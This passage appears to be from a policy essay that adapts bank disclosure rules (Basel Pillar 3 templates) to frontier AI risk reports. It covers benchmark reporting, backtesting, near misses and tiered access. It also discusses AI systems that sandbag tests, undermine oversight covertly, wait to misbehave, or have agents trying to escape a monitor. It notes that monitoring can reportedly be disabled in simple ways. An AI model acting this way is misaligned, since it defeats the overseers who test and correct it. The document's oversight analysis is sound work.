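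Any number would be partly a guess, and opponents could quote it in court, as campaigners have done with Dario Amodei's 25%. A wide range would still be more useful than an adjective like "low", because readers could see from "0.01% to 1%", for example, that the company's experts differ by a factor of 100.

The developer should also list the assumptions that affect the number most, and recalculate it with less favourable ones. Readers of template CR6 can recalculate a bank's figures this way because the template contains the main inputs to the risk-weight formula. Much of Anthropic's case depends on its models lacking strong "covert capabilities", meaning that they couldn't undermine the company's oversight without leaving evidence. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did.

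Suppose a developer puts its yearly risk at 0.1% if that assumption holds and 5% if it doesn't, and is 95% sure that it holds. The overall risk is then about 0.35%, and nearly three quarters of it comes from the chance that the assumption is wrong. If the developer published only the 0.1% figure, it would leave out most of its own estimate of the risk. Varying one assumption at a time could still miss some of the risk, because assumptions can fail together. For example, a model that can fool the monitoring may well be able to fool the tests too.

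### Test results and an outside comparison

Template CR9 gives the number of borrowers behind each default rate, but AI test results often lack this kind of detail. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines the spring 2025 model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports were among the most detailed of their time, but none gave a sample question from the tests on chemical and biological weapons. None fully described the elicitation, meaning testers' efforts to draw out everything a model can do, for example with better prompts, extra tools or repeated attempts.

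One of Anthropic's tests had 33 questions, so a score of 70% would have had a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. Google compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that it detected the test and underperformed. Readers cannot tell which unless they know how hard the testers tried. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes counting the hours that experts spend attacking a model and weighting them by the experts' independence and access. On Mehta's illustrative scale, an hour with full access to the model's internals counts as 1 and an hour with only the public interface as 0.2. A developer that advertised 1,000 hours of testing through the public interface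 would get credit for at most 200.

Developers have good reasons not to publish whole tests, since future models might train on the questions and some answers could help an attacker. Publishing a single harmless sample question would avoid most of that danger.

Banks must also show, in templates CMS1 and CMS2, what their risk-weighted assets would be under the regulator's weights. The AI equivalent would be a common outside test, with its results published beside the developer's own. The Virology Capabilities Test, in which models look for problems in laboratory procedures, shows how much an outside test can matter.

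| Version of the test | Older model, o1 | Newer model, o3 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's report: pick one correct answer | 59% | 59% |
| The test maker's version: pick all the correct answers | 35% | 44% |

In OpenAI's figures, the newer model appeared no better at this work, but SecureBio, which made the test, found a clear improvement. Scores on the easier version of the test had probably reached their ceiling. OpenAI stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only later, so OpenAI doesn't appear to have meant to mislead. But anyone who read only OpenAI's report would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

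Anthropic uses its own version of the public Epoch Capabilities Index. A day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic changed the card's wording to distinguish its version from the public leaderboard. Printing both scores would have been even clearer.

A common test will suit some AI models badly, just as the regulator's risk weights suit some banks badly. Developers may also train towards the test, and the best models may soon get nearly everything right, so an outside body would need to keep the questions secret and replace them often.

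### Predictions and changes in method

A bank that fills in CR9 has to show how its past estimates turned out. A developer could do something similar by publishing dated predictions and scoring them in its next report.

Anthropic could already forecast its models' capabilities using CoBench, its test of how often a model can find the cause of a problem that the company has already solved. According to Mowshowitz, the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. Anthropic could have added the chance that one of its models would pass 75% by February 2027. It currently promises to grade itself in public only on its safety goals, which are about its own work, so it could meet every goal while underestimating what its models can do.

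Suppose a developer makes 20 predictions that each give a worrying result a 10% chance, and six of those results occur. If the predictions were independent and the 10% estimates were accurate, six or more would occur only about 1% of the time. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0, so lower is better. This developer scores 0.25, and one that had said 30% each time would score 0.21.

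Predictions about AI aren't independent, because a surge in progress would make many of them wrong at once, much as a recession raises defaults across a bank's loan book. A developer could also choose questions it was sure to get right. Outsiders should therefore set at least some of the questions, and every developer should answer the same ones.

If the developer changes its methods between reports, readers need a list of the changes, with results from the old and new methods side by side. Template CR8 does part of this for banks. Anthropic also lists its changes, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons now considers only whether AI can replace scarce human expertise. Readers would want to know whether any current model would have crossed the old threshold. Rerunning old tests takes time, but one report with both sets of results would usually be enough.

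The date of a report can also distort it. In 2018 the Basel Committee warned about possible "window dressing", in which banks briefly cut their trading around reporting dates to publish better leverage ratios. An Anthropic report covers the models in use on one date, no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic's policy reduces the problem by requiring the company to report notable lapses in its safeguards since the previous report, including temporary ones.

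### Dissent, redactions and a named reviewer

Pillar 3 has no template for reporting disagreement inside a bank. The nearest equivalent is the confidential loan data in which several banks give the same borrower different probabilities of default. AI developers could improve on Pillar 3 by publishing the spread of staff estimates, which would show readers how uncertain the company is. If the median employee puts a risk at 0.1% and a tenth of employees put it above 2%, the company shouldn't publish 0.1% alone.

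In 2025, Anthropic published its pilot report with a critique by its internal Stress-Testing Team. Under its current policy, internal feedback goes to the chief executive and the board, but the company doesn't have to publish it. Employees might soften their views if colleagues could identify them, so an anonymous survey would probably work better than signed objections. After finding problems with Anthropic's survey of 16 employees, METR recommended a larger sample and more finely graded answer options.

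Pillar 3 lets a bank withhold confidential details if it says so and describes the subject in general terms. An AI developer should go further and include a redaction statement like METR's. Anthropic has promised to mark every redaction and to try to give a brief reason for each, but the reason may not help readers much. In its February report, for example, Anthropic redacted an entire appendix, including the title.

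A report with no redactions can still rely on unpublished evidence, as Anthropic's February chapter on automated research did. A good statement would therefore list the unpublished evidence behind each conclusion, as well as the redacted passages.

The last item, assurance by a named reviewer, goes further than most bank disclosure, since a Pillar 3 report needs only a senior officer's signature. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review if one of its reports covers "highly capable" models and has significant redactions. The reviewer can't have a financial interest in the company and must state whether the redactions affect any disagreement with the company's claims. But Anthropic's executives, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body meant to represent the company's public mission) decide whether the redactions are significant.

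In November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold it uses to define "highly capable." Its next report is due by mid-February 2027. If that report contains significant redactions, the July version of the policy would require a full outside review.

A reviewer's approval can go out of date quickly. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so about three would appear between yearly audits. They expect assurance about a company's decision-making to last longer than assurance about a particular model. The reviewer should therefore date the approval and list the models it covers.

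### An invented developer's report

The table shows how the items could work together, using entries that a hypothetical developer publishes in August. The developer's main concern is that AI agents working inside the company might escape its control.

| Entry | Developer's figure | Other evidence in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Serious escape attempts, next 12 months | 20 | In February it predicted 5 in six months, and 12 occurred |
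| Share of attempts its monitor misses | 5% (20 of 400 staged attempts) | 20% on a common outside test (40 of 200) |
| Change in method | New test of the monitor since June | The same monitor missed 18% on the old test |
| Chance that a missed attempt becomes a catastrophe | 1 in 1,000 | Highest of ten staff estimates: 1 in 100 |
| Chance of a catastrophe, next 12 months | 0.1% (range 0.05% to 0.2%) | A named reviewer saw all the test records |

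An analyst would first check the arithmetic. If the monitor misses 5% of 20 attempts a year, one attempt gets through each year. If one in 1,000 of those becomes a catastrophe, the annual risk is 0.1%, which matches the published figure.

The February prediction was much too low. If attempts are independent and the forecast of 5 had been accurate, the chance of seeing 12 or more would have been below 1%. The developer seems to have learned from this, since its new forecast of 20 a year is close to the recent pace of 24.

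The monitor's miss rate is the optimistic entry. It was 5% on the developer's test and 20% on the outside one. Chance can't explain the gap, because the margins of error run from about 3% to 8% on the first test and from about 15% to 26% on the second. The developer's previous test, which it designed itself, gave 18%, and that result can't be explained by the outside test including attacks that the developer's systems make impossible. The new test is probably easier, and the analyst should ask why the developer switched.

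If the miss rate is 20%, four attempts a year get through and the risk is 0.4%, twice the top of the published range. The analyst worked this out without confidential records, but no outsider could have done the calculation if the developer had published only its own test result and the word "low".

Nothing in the table tests the figure of 1 in 1,000. If the most worried employee is right about it, the risk is 4%. The named reviewer can confirm that the developer counted its tests correctly, but has no record of past catastrophes to compare with the estimate.

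### Why ten quiet years prove so little

Suppose a developer claims a yearly catastrophe risk of 0.1% and the truth is 1%. Ten years without a catastrophe would favour the claim by

$$\frac{(1-0.001)^{10}}{(1-0.01)^{10}}\approx\frac{0.990}{0.904}\approx 1.09$$

to 1. A reader who started out thinking the two figures equally likely would be only 52% confident in the developer's figure after a decade. It would take about 250 quiet years to favour it by 10 to 1.

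A bank's loan book provides evidence much faster. If borrowers default independently and 10 of 2,000 default in a year, the result favours a PD of 0.5% over one of 1% by about 22 to 1. Real borrowers share an economy, so the true ratio is lower, but a few years of CR9 data can still expose a serious error.

Pooling data from several developers doesn't help much. If five had the same risk and all went ten years without a catastrophe, the ratio would rise to about 1.6 to 1. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, even though developers replace their models every few months. A catastrophe would be stronger evidence, favouring the 1% figure by about 10 to 1, but the purpose of the assessment is to avoid one.

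A developer can therefore underestimate its risk by a factor of ten throughout its existence, whether deliberately or by mistake, without its track record showing it. A bank that underestimated default probabilities by as much would usually have to explain the discrepancy within a few years.

### Near misses and other substitutes

Because the outcome that matters is so rare, the backtest has to use more frequent events. One option is to test forecasts of what models will be able to do, since many safety arguments depend on a model not yet having some dangerous ability. If such abilities repeatedly arrive earlier than a developer forecast, readers should distrust its claim that the next one is still a year away.

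A published AI risk assessment would also need to report near misses, in which a system almost caused harm. Banks make a similar disclosure in template OR1, which reports ten years of losses from causes such as fraud and system failures. When the Basel Committee proposed the template, banks objected that disclosing details of the money they had set aside for lawsuits could weaken their legal position, and the Committee let them leave those details out. AI developers would probably raise the same objection, since states and campaigners are now suing them.

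To interpret a count of near misses, readers need to know how many chances there were for one to happen. The three incidents that Anthropic reported in July 2026 work out at one in about 47,000 test runs. In a follow-up letter to the company, the office of Texas congressman Greg Casar complained that Anthropic hadn't fully explained which period, models and kinds of test those runs covered. Readers need the period to calculate a yearly rate, and the kinds of test to tell how far the rate applies to ordinary use.

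Readers would also want incidents counted separately by circumstance. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a misconfiguration had given the company's models internet access in the three July cases. In another incident, the UK's AI Security Institute had given Claude Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. A better-configured test environment could have prevented the July cases but not the other incident.

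Safeguard failures are probably the easiest substitute to measure, because a developer can stage as many attacks as it likes. It can also report how much of the time each safeguard was running. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's biological filters were off for one group of contractors for eleven months, and an assessment that assumed full coverage would have been wrong for that whole period.

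Anthropic's August report gives the right kind of figures on its internal monitoring. According to Mowshowitz, a second filtering stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems. These figures help readers judge how much to trust a monitoring log that shows few alerts.

None of this tests the final step from a near miss to a catastrophe, and the number of near misses could fall as the danger grows. Mowshowitz argues that a model clever enough to see the drawbacks of misbehaving may wait until it is likely to succeed. A year with few incidents could then mean either that the model is well behaved or that it is waiting. The count can also rise because a developer has started looking harder. Bad headlines about every incident give developers some reason to look less hard, so they should report how much they searched as well as what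 they found.

I would expect these substitutes to work best against ordinary optimism, such as an easy test or a forecast that keeps slipping.

### What only some readers should see

A full list of the attacks that got past a biological filter would help the next attacker. Details of how AI speeds up a company's research could help its competitors. AI models may also learn from a published assessment, since developers train them on public text. Mowshowitz reports that there are simple ways to disable some of Anthropic's monitoring, and that Anthropic's models didn't mention them when asked to guess the system's main weaknesses. Publishing a description of these methods could reveal them to later models.

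Tiered access means giving different readers different amounts of detail. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes sending technical details of current and planned models only to governments. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive risk assessments, descriptions of safeguards, and reports of incidents, including near misses. A developer would get this information only if it contributed its own, which gives it a reason to take part.

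That proposal deals mainly with private reporting, so it needs a public tier as well. For the invented developer's monitor, the division might look like this:

| Reader | What they would see |
|---|---|
| Public | Both miss rates, the sample sizes, the change of test and the reviewer's conclusion |
| Independent experts and participating developers | The kinds of attack that the monitor missed, and records of real attempts |
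| Government | The same records, plus how the company trains and uses the agents |

Gomez and colleagues list ways to reduce the risk of leaks when auditors see sensitive material. One is a clean room, a secure environment where auditors can study evidence but not take it away. Another is to limit how long auditors have access and how much they can retrieve. Gomez and colleagues wrote about a company's internal auditors, but outside reviewers could work under the same restrictions.

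A published AI risk assessment would need to include a statement from a reviewer who has checked the published figures against the private evidence. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed reporting standard for AI tests, recommends that developers show withheld details to an independent body and publish a statement from it. Readers would still have to trust that body, but they would know who it is and what it has checked.

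Private access can fail too, as it did with JPMorgan's regulator, so experts in the middle tier would need time to read the evidence and freedom to complain publicly. The developer also shouldn't decide alone which tier a fact belongs in, since it can have trouble telling an embarrassing fact from a dangerous one. An outside body could set the categories in advance.

Some redactions could also be temporary. A security gap is safer to describe after the developer has closed it, and a training method loses commercial value when competitors have found a better one. Because AI advances quickly, publishing the withheld evidence after a year might do a developer little harm, and outsiders could then check whether the redactions had been justified.

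### How existing proposals compare

STREAM is the most detailed existing standard. Its 28 criteria include the number of questions, the model version and the safeguards active during a test. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts and wrote a three-page template, so a developer could start using it quickly. When Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the three reports from 2025, they found that 16 of 23 criteria were each met, wholly or partly, by at least one report. No single test met nearly as many. Google's best-documented test met 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and Anthropic's met 11 of 23. Developers could therefore improve their reports considerably by copying each other.

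So far the standard covers only question-and-answer tests on chemical and biological risks. It also measures how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is, so a developer could meet every criterion with an easy test and an optimistic conclusion.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) grades companies on how much they disclose about their models. The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Some of the fall may come from the new questions and new companies in the 2025 edition. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. The index takes this as a sign that these companies want to avoid a bad score but see little benefit in a very good one.

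Companies that prepared their own transparency reports and worked more closely with the index scored considerably higher, so a score partly reflects effort. Like Nier and Baumann's count of bank disclosures, the index measures how much companies disclose, not how accurate it is.

Mehta borrows most directly from banking, adapting six mechanisms from Basel III, the post-crisis version of the rules. Under the AI equivalent of Pillar 3, developers would publish how much computing power they use, their safety results and their incident counts. The equivalent of risk-weighted assets is a model's training compute multiplied by its autonomy and its reach, each scored from 0 to 1.

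Mehta expects developers to game this score, as banks gamed risk weights, and so wants them to publish a standardised version beside their own. Suppose a model has a compute figure of 100, and its developer rates its autonomy at 0.3 and its reach at 0.2, giving a score of 6. If the standard tables put both factors at 0.5, the standardised score is 25, and the developer would have to explain why its own is so much lower.

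Mehta scores autonomy and reach relative to the industry's leading systems, so the autonomy ratings would stay the same if every developer's agents became twice as autonomous. Crockett had the same worry about comparing banks with each other.

Mehta acknowledges that the analogy is limited because nobody continuously reprices an AI developer's risk as a bank's creditors do, AI develops over weeks or quarters rather than a long credit cycle, and no central bank could step in after a failure. Mehta also accepts that ratios and buffers might give false assurance, and says regulators should therefore test and correct them in pilot exercises before relying on them.

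The table compares what STREAM, Mehta's proposal and Anthropic's own policy would require.

| Item | STREAM | Mehta | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability or range for each threat | No | A score instead | No |
| Effect of key assumptions | For test conditions | Ranges for the score's inputs | No |
| Test methods and sample sizes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Common outside comparison | Differences from the usual method | Yes | No |
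| Dated predictions, scored later | Predictions, without scoring | No | Only goals for its own work |
| Log of changes in method | No | No | Mainly changes in safeguards |
| Internal dissent | Yes | No | Not in public |
| Redaction statement | Yes | No | Yes |
| Named reviewer | For withheld details | Audit rights | In some cases |

None of the three calls for a probability or requires a developer to score its earlier predictions about risk. An optimistic developer is unlikely to volunteer either, because these two items would be the most likely to expose its optimism. Both would also take little work to add, since a developer that can rate a risk as "low" must already have some idea of what it means by the word.
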